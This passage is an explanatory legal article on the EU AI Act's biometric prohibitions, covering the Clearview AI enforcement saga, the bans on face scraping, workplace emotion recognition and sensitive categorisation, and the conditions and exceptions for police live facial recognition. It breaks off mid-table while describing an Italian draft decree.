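# Biometric bans in the EU AI Act and the human dignity argument against facial surveillance

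## Where did the EU's biometric bans come from?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It grades AI systems by risk. Most carry light duties or none. "High-risk" systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, and four of those bans concern biometric data, meaning personal data that technical processing extracts from bodily or behavioural traits such as a face, a voice or a gait. The four have applied since 2 February 2025:

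- Nobody may sell or use AI that builds or expands facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, the automated bulk collection of face images without aiming at particular people.
- In workplaces and in education, nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use AI to assign individuals to groups by sensitive traits, such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation, on the basis of their biometric data.
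- Police may not use AI to identify people live and at a distance in publicly accessible places, outside a list of exceptions.

### How face matching works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding or vector. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person produce vectors that are close together and pictures of different people produce vectors that are far apart. To compare two faces, the software measures how close their vectors are, often using the cosine of the angle between them, and gives the result as a similarity score. The score never makes a match certain, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches but causes the software to miss more true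 ones.

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks a face against its owner's stored vector. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the software compares an unknown face with every vector in a database and returns the closest. False matches in identification increase with the size of the database. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons (an illustrative rate), a phone's owner will hardly ever notice, but a search will produce about one false match in a database of a million images and 30,000 in a database of 30 billion.

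### The Clearview AI case

Dutch investigators estimated that the database of Clearview AI, a New York company, held roughly thirty billion images. The company became the test of whether existing law could stop this kind of collection.

Clearview's crawlers search the public internet for faces. The sources include social media, news sites, mugshots and American public databases of convicted people, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The software stores each image with its vector and accompanying data, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British appeal ruling. Clearview has more recently claimed to have over 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. A client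 uploads a photograph and receives a report of the images with the most similar vectors. Each result links to where the picture appeared, which can let the client find a stranger's name in seconds.

noyb says Walmart and Bank of America were among Clearview's users. Since a settlement with American civil liberties campaigners, the company has served only criminal and national security investigators, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Clearview €30.5m for database* (2024).

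The New York Times exposed Clearview AI's business in 2020, and complaints to European regulators followed in 2021. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing personal data without a legal basis, and its Article 9 bans nearly all use of biometric data to identify people. Italy's authority fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022, prohibited further scraping of people in Italy and ordered the company to erase the data it held, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Greece's authority imposed the same fine and similar orders in July 2022. The Greek case began when the group Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of a person who had tried to see their own data, according to the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022).

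France followed in October 2022 with another €20 million fine and an order to stop processing people's data and delete it within two months. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and in April 2023 the French regulator added a penalty of €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). Austria's authority imposed no fine, but according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), it held in May 2023 that turning a face into a vector is itself processing of biometric data. It also held that Clearview's purpose was unrelated to the one for which the complainant's pictures were first put online.

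The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in a decision of 16 May 2024 that it announced on 3 September. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* sets out the grounds. Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands (Article 6), and it processed biometric data in breach of Article 9. It did not properly inform people that it held their data, left two access requests unanswered and did nothing to help people make such requests. It also lacked the EU representative that the GDPR requires of a company in its position.

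The other findings depend on Clearview's lack of a legal basis for processing the data. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not override. The Dutch authority held that Clearview's business interests did not qualify, and that the processing was the core of its service rather than incidental to it, according to the Library of Congress's summary of the decision. Austria took a less strict approach, weighing the commercial interest and finding it clearly outweighed. The Dutch authority also counted it against Clearview that its database included minors and that it had knowingly continued after other authorities sanctioned it. Along with the fine, the Dutch authority issued four orders to end the violations, backed by up to €5.1 million in further penalties, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands'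 DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

Clearview has argued throughout that European law does not apply to it. In Insurance Journal's *Clearview AI Fined by Dutch Agency for Facial Recognition Database* (2024), Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process". Hoan Ton-That, then the company's head, had said much the same about France in 2022, according to Fortune (2024).

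Having no European customers is a weaker defence than it sounds. Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, but it also covers those whose processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour there. It is debatable whether keeping a searchable database of faces counts as monitoring, and only British courts have had to address that question.

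### The British appeal and the unpaid fines

Press accounts of the British case conflict. DutchNews.nl's 2024 report that Clearview had overturned its fine there is out of date, and Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* overstates the outcome by reporting that the fine was restored.

The UK Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. In October 2023 a first-instance tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. As the barristers' chambers 11KBW explain in *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the GDPR's territorial scope but outside the subject matter it covers. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal set that decision aside. It held that working for foreign police forces did not take Clearview outside the law's scope, and that "behavioural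 monitoring" could include passively collecting and sorting data, with no human watching, that somebody else might later use to profile a person. It then sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's challenge to the fine itself, which no court has yet upheld.

Jurisdiction is also unsettled. Clearview got permission to appeal on 19 December 2025 (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*), and the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also contends that its processing falls outside the law because it forms part of services to foreign states. Privacy International, a charity intervening on the regulator's side,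 replied that a private company cannot rely on its clients' exemption, and pointed out that Clearview claims no state immunity of its own (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

In the EU, Clearview AI neither contested the decisions nor paid the fines. The Italian, Greek, French and Dutch fines total €95.7 million. France's was still unpaid in September 2024, when the Dutch regulator admitted that it did not expect to collect its own either, DutchNews.nl reported. Italy's was unpaid in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, and an Italian commissioner was working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to get the company officially notified.

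The obstacle is mostly American law. A regulator that finds nothing to seize in Europe has to ask a US court for help, and the uniform act that many states use as a model for their rules on foreign money judgments excludes "a fine or other penalty". The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson notes that a judge could still enforce a fine out of comity, the courtesy that courts extend to foreign legal systems, but calls that possibility unpredictable. The investigative outlet Solomon (2025) blames a "legal vacuum", since no treaty between the US and countries such as Greece covers these fines. The regulators were unsure enough of their options to commission the EDPB's *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024), a study of how to collect fines in the United States.

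On 28 October 2025, noyb tried another approach by filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, as Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austria did so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. A criminal case can reach individuals, and noyb argues that executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. However, a complaint only asks prosecutors to act and is not a charge.

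People often cite Clearview as proof that data protection law was not enough, and the case does show that the law was hard to enforce against a company outside Europe. The Italian, Greek, French, Austrian and Dutch authorities all found Clearview's processing illegal under the GDPR, but they had no way to make the company obey. A flat ban on scraping means regulators don't have to weigh interests, and it gives every company in Europe a clear rule, but it doesn't help regulators collect a fine from a company in New York.

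### From one ban to four

Europeans disagreed about whether the technique itself was unacceptable. Even Aleid Wolfsen, the chairman of the Dutch authority, accepted that police might need facial recognition in exceptional cases, though not from a commercial business. In 2024, according to the Library of Congress, Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police search databases like Clearview's, after journalists' use of a similar tool led to the capture of a domestic terrorist who had been hunted for decades. There was the same disagreement throughout the making of the AI Act.

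The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, before any of the fines. It contained one of the four biometric bans, the one on live identification by police, and that ban already had exceptions. In June the EU's data protection authorities called for much wider prohibitions in their Joint Opinion. In October 2021 the European Parliament also called for a wider ban. Its non-binding resolution on AI in criminal justice sought to prohibit the use of private facial recognition databases in law enforcement, citing Clearview's as the example. National governments kept the police exceptions in their common position of December 2022.

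Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It removed every exception to the ban on live identification and added the other three bans. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for police, with exceptions | Full ban, for everyone | Ban for police, with exceptions and safeguards |
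| Untargeted scraping of faces | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk in some police and border uses | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education only |
| Categorisation by sensitive traits | Duty to inform people | Ban | Ban, narrower than Parliament's |

Parliament won new bans mainly where they did little to restrict police and border authorities, and gave way where governments wanted to keep a tool. It also gave way on retrospective identification, in which police search stored footage later. Parliament had wanted to ban this except with a judge's approval in serious cases, but the final Act treats it as high-risk instead. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the governments did so in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans applied six months later.

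### Fines, enforcers and the 2026 amendment

The maximum fine for breaking one of the bans is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4%. The AI Act's penalty rules took effect only on 2 August 2025, so the bans carried no fines for their first six months.

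Each government chooses the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the bans, the kind of body that otherwise checks product safety. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions and can fine them up to €1.5 million. Member states also decide to what extent their public authorities can be fined, which matters a good deal for a ban aimed at the police.

The Digital Omnibus, the first amendment to the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

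Neither change alters the four biometric bans, which do not cover retrospective identification or emotion recognition outside work and education. Both are high-risk uses, and the delay means the AI Act's main safeguards for them will not apply until December 2027.

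## What do the bans on face scraping, emotion recognition and sensitive categorisation forbid?

The bans on face scraping, emotion recognition and sensitive categorisation apply to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses it. So a software company may not sell European employers a tool for detecting their staff's anger, and an employer may not use such a tool, even if it built the tool itself. The ban on live police identification applies only to deployers.

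Each ban has several conditions and applies only to practices that meet all of them. Article 5 states these conditions briefly, so companies and regulators rely on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret each condition and give examples. The Commission published the Guidelines in draft on 4 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission's Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

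### Untargeted scraping of faces

Article 5(1)(e) forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or expands a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. The draft Guidelines define a "database" as any collection organised for rapid search by computer. It can be temporary or decentralised, and facial recognition need not be its only purpose.

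The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner. A crawler that respects websites' opt-out signals is still untargeted. Posting your own picture on social media does not mean you consent to its inclusion in a face database. Searches for a particular person or group are targeted, so police could use a crawler to look for one wanted criminal or for the victims whom human traffickers advertise online.

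A company might try to use that distinction to get round the ban by scraping one group at a time, say the residents of one city after another, and calling each round targeted. Under the draft Guidelines, the ban still applies if the result is functionally the same as scraping everyone from the outset. If a system mixes targeted and untargeted searches, the untargeted part is illegal.

The Commission's main example of a forbidden system describes Clearview AI without naming it, but the ban may not apply to Clearview. The AI Act covers a foreign company if it supplies its system in the EU or if the system's output is used there, and Clearview says it has no European customers. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule, so a company that scrapes European faces for American police could be subject to the GDPR but not the AI Act.

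The main criticism of the ban is that it covers collecting faces but not searching them. A company subject to the Act could stop scraping and still sell searches of its existing database. The Commission accepts this. Under its draft Guidelines, only data protection law applies to databases from before February 2025 that nobody expands by AI scraping. The Commission replies that data protection law is strict enough, since neither the GDPR nor the Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for police and criminal justice, offers any legal basis for building such a database by untargeted scraping. Regulators can also order a company to delete its data, but the Clearview case showed that such orders are hard to enforce against a company outside Europe.

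Face search engines are a harder case. The draft Guidelines treat a system that receives a picture and then searches the internet for the same face as targeted scraping, and the Commission doubts that the matches would even form a "database". This describes a tool that starts looking only after the user uploads a photo. PimEyes, a search engine open to anyone, says in *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* that it can search billions of images and return results in under five seconds. No crawler can visit that much of the web in that time, so PimEyes almost certainly compares the photo with an index it compiled earlier from whatever faces it came across. That crawling was untargeted, even though each user's search is targeted. Under the Commission's rule on mixed systems, the crawling is illegal if it continues, and PimEyes' offer of alerts when new pictures of a face appear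 suggests that it does.

The ban has other limits:

- It covers only faces, so scraping voice samples to build a speaker recognition database is outside it.
- It does not apply if no AI system is involved in the scraping.
- It does not cover image collections for training or testing AI models if nobody uses them to identify people. That includes training an image generator that produces fictitious faces.

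The Commission counts a collection as a database if it *can* be used for facial recognition, yet training sets are exempt as long as nobody *uses* them for that purpose. A large set of scraped portraits with names attached fits both the definition and the exemption. The draft Guidelines don't resolve this conflict, so a developer with such a set would be wise to remove the names.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

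The ban on emotion recognition in Article 5(1)(f) also has four conditions. Someone must sell, put into service or use an AI system, the system must infer a person's emotions, this must happen in a workplace or educational institution, and the purpose must not be medical or safety-related. The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, to include intentions. A company can't avoid the ban by saying its system detects an "angry attitude" rather than anger. The law firm Hogan Lovells finds the same point in the Commission's separate guidelines on high-risk systems.

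Under the emotion recognition ban, a call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track whether its agents are angry, but it may use voice analysis to track whether its customers are, for example to help agents cope with difficult callers. The law firm Bird & Bird adds in *New EU AI Act guidelines* that the system must not track the employees at the same time. Since a phone call contains both voices, the software would have to separate them and analyse only the customer's.

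The Commission is more lenient about monitoring crowds. A system that scans a football stadium for aggressive behaviour will also scan the security guards working there. The draft Guidelines leave such a system outside the ban because employees are not its target, provided that the operator puts safeguards in place and the system does not harm the staff.

There is also a narrow allowance for training. A call centre may analyse an agent's emotions to help that agent improve, but only if the results never reach human resources and have no effect on promotion or assessment. The draft gives many other pairs of cases:

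| Setting | Forbidden | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Tracking whether employees are happy | Looking for suspicious customers, if the system does not track staff |
| Television studio | Inferring that a presenter is unhappy | Counting a presenter's smiles |
| Online exam | Detecting a student's anxiety | Tracking where a student looks |
| Language app | A school requires students to use an app that reads emotions | A learner chooses the same app at home |
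| Drama class | Judging students' interest and attention | Role-play practice that does not affect grades |

"Workplace" includes shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers as well as employees.

Smile counting could be a way around the ban on emotion recognition. The system stays legal as long as it records a visible expression and draws no conclusion about emotions, but a manager who sees that one presenter smiles half as often as the others can draw that conclusion without any AI. The Commission says that detecting expressions falls under the ban once someone uses it to infer emotions, but this would be difficult to prove if the inference happened only in the manager's head.

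The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover text analysis, because it doesn't use biometric data. It is legal to use software to judge the mood of an email from its words, but not from the rhythm of the typing, which is a bodily behaviour. Unlike the GDPR's definition of biometric data, the AI Act's does not require that the data can identify anyone, so heartbeats and brain activity count too.

The Court of Justice could reject this limit, because Article 5(1)(f) never mentions biometric data. It refers only to AI systems that infer emotions. The European Commission takes the biometric condition from the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system", a term the ban does not use, to keep the ban consistent with the rest of the Act. If the Court preferred the literal wording, an employer could no longer use AI to scan staff chats for signs of frustration.

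The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover fatigue detection, because Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions. A system that warns a tired pilot or lorry driver therefore needs no exception.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. Therapeutic uses need a certified medical device, and the draft allows tools that help autistic employees or students, or make workplaces and schools more accessible to blind or deaf people. General wellbeing doesn't qualify, so an employer may not monitor staff for stress, burnout or depression, even with good intentions. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer could monitor concentration where people handle dangerous machines or chemicals, but it could not use the data to assess performance, and it would have to show that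 nothing less intrusive would work. Member states may go further than the Act to protect workers, for instance by removing the medical exception at work.

### Can software read emotions from a face?

The ban on emotion recognition rests partly on doubts about whether the technology works. Recital 44 cites its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Those terms come from psychology, and the Commission points to a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, for the scientific criticism.

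The reviewers went through more than 1,000 studies to test the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression. They asked whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel the emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. The pattern held only weakly. Adults scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry, more often than chance, but they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentrating.

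Suppose, as an invented example, that an employer records an employee at 1,000 moments and the employee is angry in 50 of them. The employee scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. A detector that identified every scowl correctly would flag about 63 moments, but the employee would be angry in only 15 of them. If the employer treated each scowl as a sign of anger, the detector would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments, and about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

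Better image recognition doesn't fix this. An AI model can score very well on photographs of actors posing anger because the pose is a convention that software, like people, can learn. The score doesn't measure whether the model can tell what somebody feels. Systems that combine the face with voice, heart rate and context might do better, and findings about faces alone can't rule that out.

The scientific objection to emotion recognition would disappear if someone built an accurate detector, but employees would then have even less privacy. The second reason for the ban is that workers and students depend on the people watching them and can't easily refuse, and this matters more in the long run because it would still apply to an accurate detector.

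### The gap for police and border authorities

Critics turn that second reason against the Act. It classifies emotion recognition by police and migration authorities as high-risk but doesn't ban it, although the European Parliament had wanted a ban. Yet an asylum seeker has less power against a border guard than an employee has against a manager, and a suspect in a police interview isn't free to leave. If the software misreads faces in an office, it will also misread them at a border, where a mistake could deny someone protection from persecution.

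The Act requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is running by the time they first encounter it, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in its *EU AI Act update*. Giving notice does not make a forbidden use legal, so an employer can't avoid the ban by putting up a sign. The duty doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so police may not have to tell anyone.

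The European Commission considered the gap in its first annual review of the bans, *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It would recommend a change only if the bans did not cover a new or emerging practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU law did not regulate that practice sufficiently.

Most member states that took part saw no need to change the list of bans. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, although the European Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as content with the list. Many suggestions concerned emotion recognition, and several respondents asked for a ban on its use in migration. The Commission declined for the time being, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people adequately, and marked the subject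 for further consideration.

This is a poor argument, because nobody could have produced evidence that the high-risk rules were failing before they began to apply. They had not begun to apply when the Commission wrote the review in May 2026, and they will not apply to these systems until December 2027. The Commission more convincingly notes that other law applies in the meantime, including data protection law and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. But neither stops a border authority from testing whether a traveller "looks" deceptive if national law gives it a basis to do so.

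### Categorisation by sensitive traits

The ban in Article 5(1)(g) applies only when five conditions hold: someone sells, puts into service or uses a system; the system is for biometric categorisation; it categorises people individually; it relies on their biometric data; and its purpose is to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union.

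The ban on sensitive categorisation does not cover age, sex, disability or health, so it does not apply to a billboard that guesses the age and sex of passers-by to choose an advertisement. The Act instead classes systems as high-risk if they sort people by sensitive or protected traits outside the ban.

In one of the draft's examples, a forbidden system analyses the photos that people upload to a social network, guesses their political orientation and sends them matching political messages. But an online shop may analyse a customer's face to show how a product would look on it. The Act exempts features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The shop's filter can meet that test because it has no use apart from the sale. The political targeting fails it because sending a message does not technically require analysing a face.

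The ban covers a system that infers religion from a face or a tattoo but not one that infers it from a headscarf or a cross on a necklace, because clothing and accessories aren't biometric data. This is odd, since the headscarf is surely the more reliable clue and its wearer could suffer the same discrimination.

The most disputed boundary is between race and skin colour. According to the draft Guidelines, a system that claims to tell a person's race from their voice is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. The distinction makes sense for a doctor who groups images by skin colour to diagnose cancer, but much less sense for a shop that flags dark-skinned customers, because the software records only their colour but the guard who gets the alert infers their race.

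The Commission handled the same problem differently for emotions, where detecting a frown becomes illegal once someone uses it to infer anger. The draft's section on categorisation has no similar sentence about skin colour, though the wording of the ban would support one. The ban covers any system that categorises people by biometric data "to deduce or infer" race, whatever feature the system measures. On that reading, sorting people by skin colour is legal only if it isn't used to infer race. This seems the better interpretation, but a regulator who adopted it would have to depart from the draft's statement that such systems are not prohibited.

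The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The best reason for this exemption is that labelling can help prevent discrimination. A developer who wants to know whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with Black women needs test images labelled by race and sex, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems may require such labelling. These labels describe items in a dataset and lead to no decision about the people pictured.

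Police may also use the exemption. In the draft's example, investigators filter a collection of suspected child abuse images by age, sex, eye colour, hair colour and scars to identify victims, and compare the hands of abusers to find suspects. Few people would object to that. But the same exemption seems to let police filter lawfully held CCTV footage by skin colour to find a suspect, in which case the label does lead to decisions about individuals. The computer does the same thing in both cases, so whether this counts as "labelling a dataset" or "categorising people" depends on how one describes it.

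The wording of the exception is also ambiguous. After the clause on lawfully acquired datasets, Article 5(1)(g) adds "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those words could exempt all police categorisation, including by religion or sexual orientation. Recital 30 points to a narrower meaning, which the Commission follows. It refers to datasets acquired in line with the law and gives sorting by hair or eye colour as an example. The line between permitted and banned categorisation therefore works for testing datasets for bias but is weak for police work, where the Law Enforcement Directive's ban on profiling that results in discrimination gives firmer protection.

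### Enforcement up to late 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, reports in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026. No fine or court ruling under these three bans appears to have become public since.

One reason is that the rules giving national authorities their market surveillance powers took effect only in August 2026, a year after the rules on fines. In May 2026 some governments still had not named their authorities. Responsibility is also split among several bodies. A draft Irish law of February 2026 would have the Workplace Relations Commission enforce the ban on emotion recognition in employment, while the data protection authority and other bodies would enforce other parts of Article 5.

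Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for forbidden AI practices, and telemarketing was among the sectors it checked (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

The search engine PimEyes is the test case in Germany. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), reported in October that PimEyes was operating as before, more than a year after the scraping ban took effect. The responsible regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, would not take a clear position, and Köver accuses the federal government of manoeuvring around the ban.

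## When may police use live facial recognition?

The ban on live identification in Article 5(1)(h) restricts only the use of the technology, so companies may still sell it to police. The ban applies only when police identify people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is missing, the system usually still counts as high-risk, and data protection law still covers it.

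### Where the ban applies

Identification is remote when software compares people with a reference database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Under the European Commission's draft Guidelines, cameras on the ceiling of a metro station identify people remotely, but a ticket gate whose sensor passengers deliberately step up to does not. An airport e-gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is also outside the ban, because it only verifies an identity. The ban can cover software that recognises people by their walk or voice, as well as a police body camera that films a whole demonstration.

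The Commission uses the example of a concert to explain the difference between real-time and retrospective identification. Identification is real-time if an AI system screens all the visitors as they come in. It is retrospective if cameras only film the visitors and police run the identification software on the recording after an incident. The Act does not say how long a delay has to be before a search stops being real-time. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place. An officer who secretly photographs somebody with a phone and searches a database on the spot may therefore be breaking the ban.

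A space is publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter it, whoever owns it and even if they need a ticket. This includes shops, stadiums, trains and doctors' offices, but not websites, prisons, border checkpoints or workplaces with badge entry. In an airport, the ban applies in the common areas but not at passport control.

"Law enforcement" includes work others do on the police's behalf. If police ask a transport company or a sports federation to provide security under their instructions and supervision, the ban covers it too.

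### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack where the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable;
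- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence in Annex II of the Act, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence, provided that national law punishes the offence with a maximum of at least four years in custody.

Annex II lists sixteen offences, including terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime, sabotage and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the others. Shoplifting is not on the list, so police may not use live facial recognition to look for a shoplifter.

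Even for a listed crime, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". In the Commission's example of a city festival, police may look for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there, but they may not compare the face of everyone at the entrances with a general watchlist in the hope of catching wanted criminals. Scanning crowds against a long watchlist is the most important thing the ban forbids, because it is the obvious everyday use of the technology.

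The requirement that police look for a "targeted individual" is looser when they are trying to stop an attack. They may know that a terrorist group plans to strike at a certain time and place, but not who will carry it out. The Commission would let them compare passers-by with a database of the group's members, so the targeted individual can be anyone in the group.

### How a request works

The Commission gives the example of police who have concrete indications that a terrorist will arrive by train in a city whose main station already has cameras capable of facial recognition. Article 5(2) to (7) sets out the requirements that apply in such a case.

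Police may use live facial recognition only if a national law authorises it, however serious the threat. Article 5 does not itself give them that power, and each member state decides whether to allow all three exceptions, some of them or none. A government that adopts such a law must notify the Commission within 30 days, and the law may be stricter than the Act.

The police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. It describes the technology and its accuracy, the reference database, how often police expect to use the system and whom it will affect, including passers-by. Police have to weigh the harm they expect without the system against its consequences for everyone's rights, and consider less intrusive alternatives. Under the Commission's draft, police need this assessment even before the general high-risk duties apply. They then register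 the system in a non-public section of an EU database.

Under Article 5, police need authorisation for each use of live facial recognition, but not to install the cameras. They send a reasoned request to a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That authority may approve the request only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the time, the area and the people sought, and the area should not normally be a whole city.

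In urgent cases, police can start using live facial recognition before they have authorisation. They must request it within 24 hours, which the Commission counts from the first biometric comparison. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results, along with any database they built for that search. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so national law has to set one.

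A match alone doesn't justify an arrest. Article 5(3) forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. A stricter rule requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately, but it is one of the requirements for high-risk systems that have been postponed.

After the operation, the police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, leaving out sensitive operational details. Both authorities report to the Commission every year. The Commission publishes aggregated figures, so the public should learn how often police use live identification, but not necessarily where.

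### What stays outside the ban

Retrospective identification is the largest omission. Under Article 26(10), police who search stored footage for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting. The article has no list of serious crimes, so a minor offence can be enough. Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Initial identification is probably the most common reason to search footage. Article 26(10) does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person, but it is one of the postponed high-risk duties. Until it applies, the Law Enforcement Directive permits police to use biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

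The ban does not cover border checkpoints because they are not publicly accessible spaces, though the street leading to one normally is. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Police and intelligence services both deal with terrorist threats, so a government could avoid Article 5 by assigning the surveillance to intelligence services. If police later use the same system for law enforcement, the ban and its safeguards apply.

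Article 5(1)(h) also doesn't cover companies acting for themselves. A bank that decides on its own to scan faces for fraudsters doesn't break the ban, but Article 9 of the GDPR forbids most such uses. The Commission also considers an organisation that looks for missing children without a police request to be outside the ban.

Critics say these gaps and exceptions leave little of the ban. Police can cover a city with suitable cameras, record everyone and identify them later, and people who know this may avoid protests even if nobody is watching live. Governments answer that a kidnapped child may be in another country by the time a retrospective search finds the car. They add that a ban with no exceptions, which the European Parliament had wanted, would stop police from using live recognition to follow an attacker from a Christmas market to the next railway station, and that each use requires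 authorisation.

The governments' argument justifies a narrow power to search live for a named person in an emergency, but it doesn't justify weaker safeguards for retrospective searches, where police have more time to find a judge.

### Hungary and the timing of a search

Whether police may use facial recognition can depend on when they identify people, as Hungary shows. In March 2025 its parliament amended the law on assemblies so that police could ban Budapest Pride. It also made attending a banned assembly a petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and let police use facial recognition to identify participants. Police send a still image to a state forensic institute, which compares it with official photographs.

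No exception in Article 5 covers people who join a banned march, so the scheme was legal under the Act only if the identification was retrospective. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, comparing an image while the person in it is still marching would be real-time identification and illegal, but comparing it the next morning would be retrospective and outside the ban. The fine is the same either way, so someone deciding whether to march has little reason to care when the comparison happens.

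Once Article 26(10) applies, it should restrict schemes like this one, because it requires a link to a *criminal* offence or one of the other listed grounds. The courts would have to decide whether a petty offence is enough.

The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with well over 100,000 people. Police then announced they would not penalise the participants, so the case never led to a ruling on what counts as real-time identification.

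### Italy's draft decree

Italy tested the exceptions more directly. Its government sent parliament a draft on 24 June 2026, which the lower house published as the Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026). The draft created three procedures:

| | Article 8 | Article 359-ter of the criminal procedure code | Article 10 |
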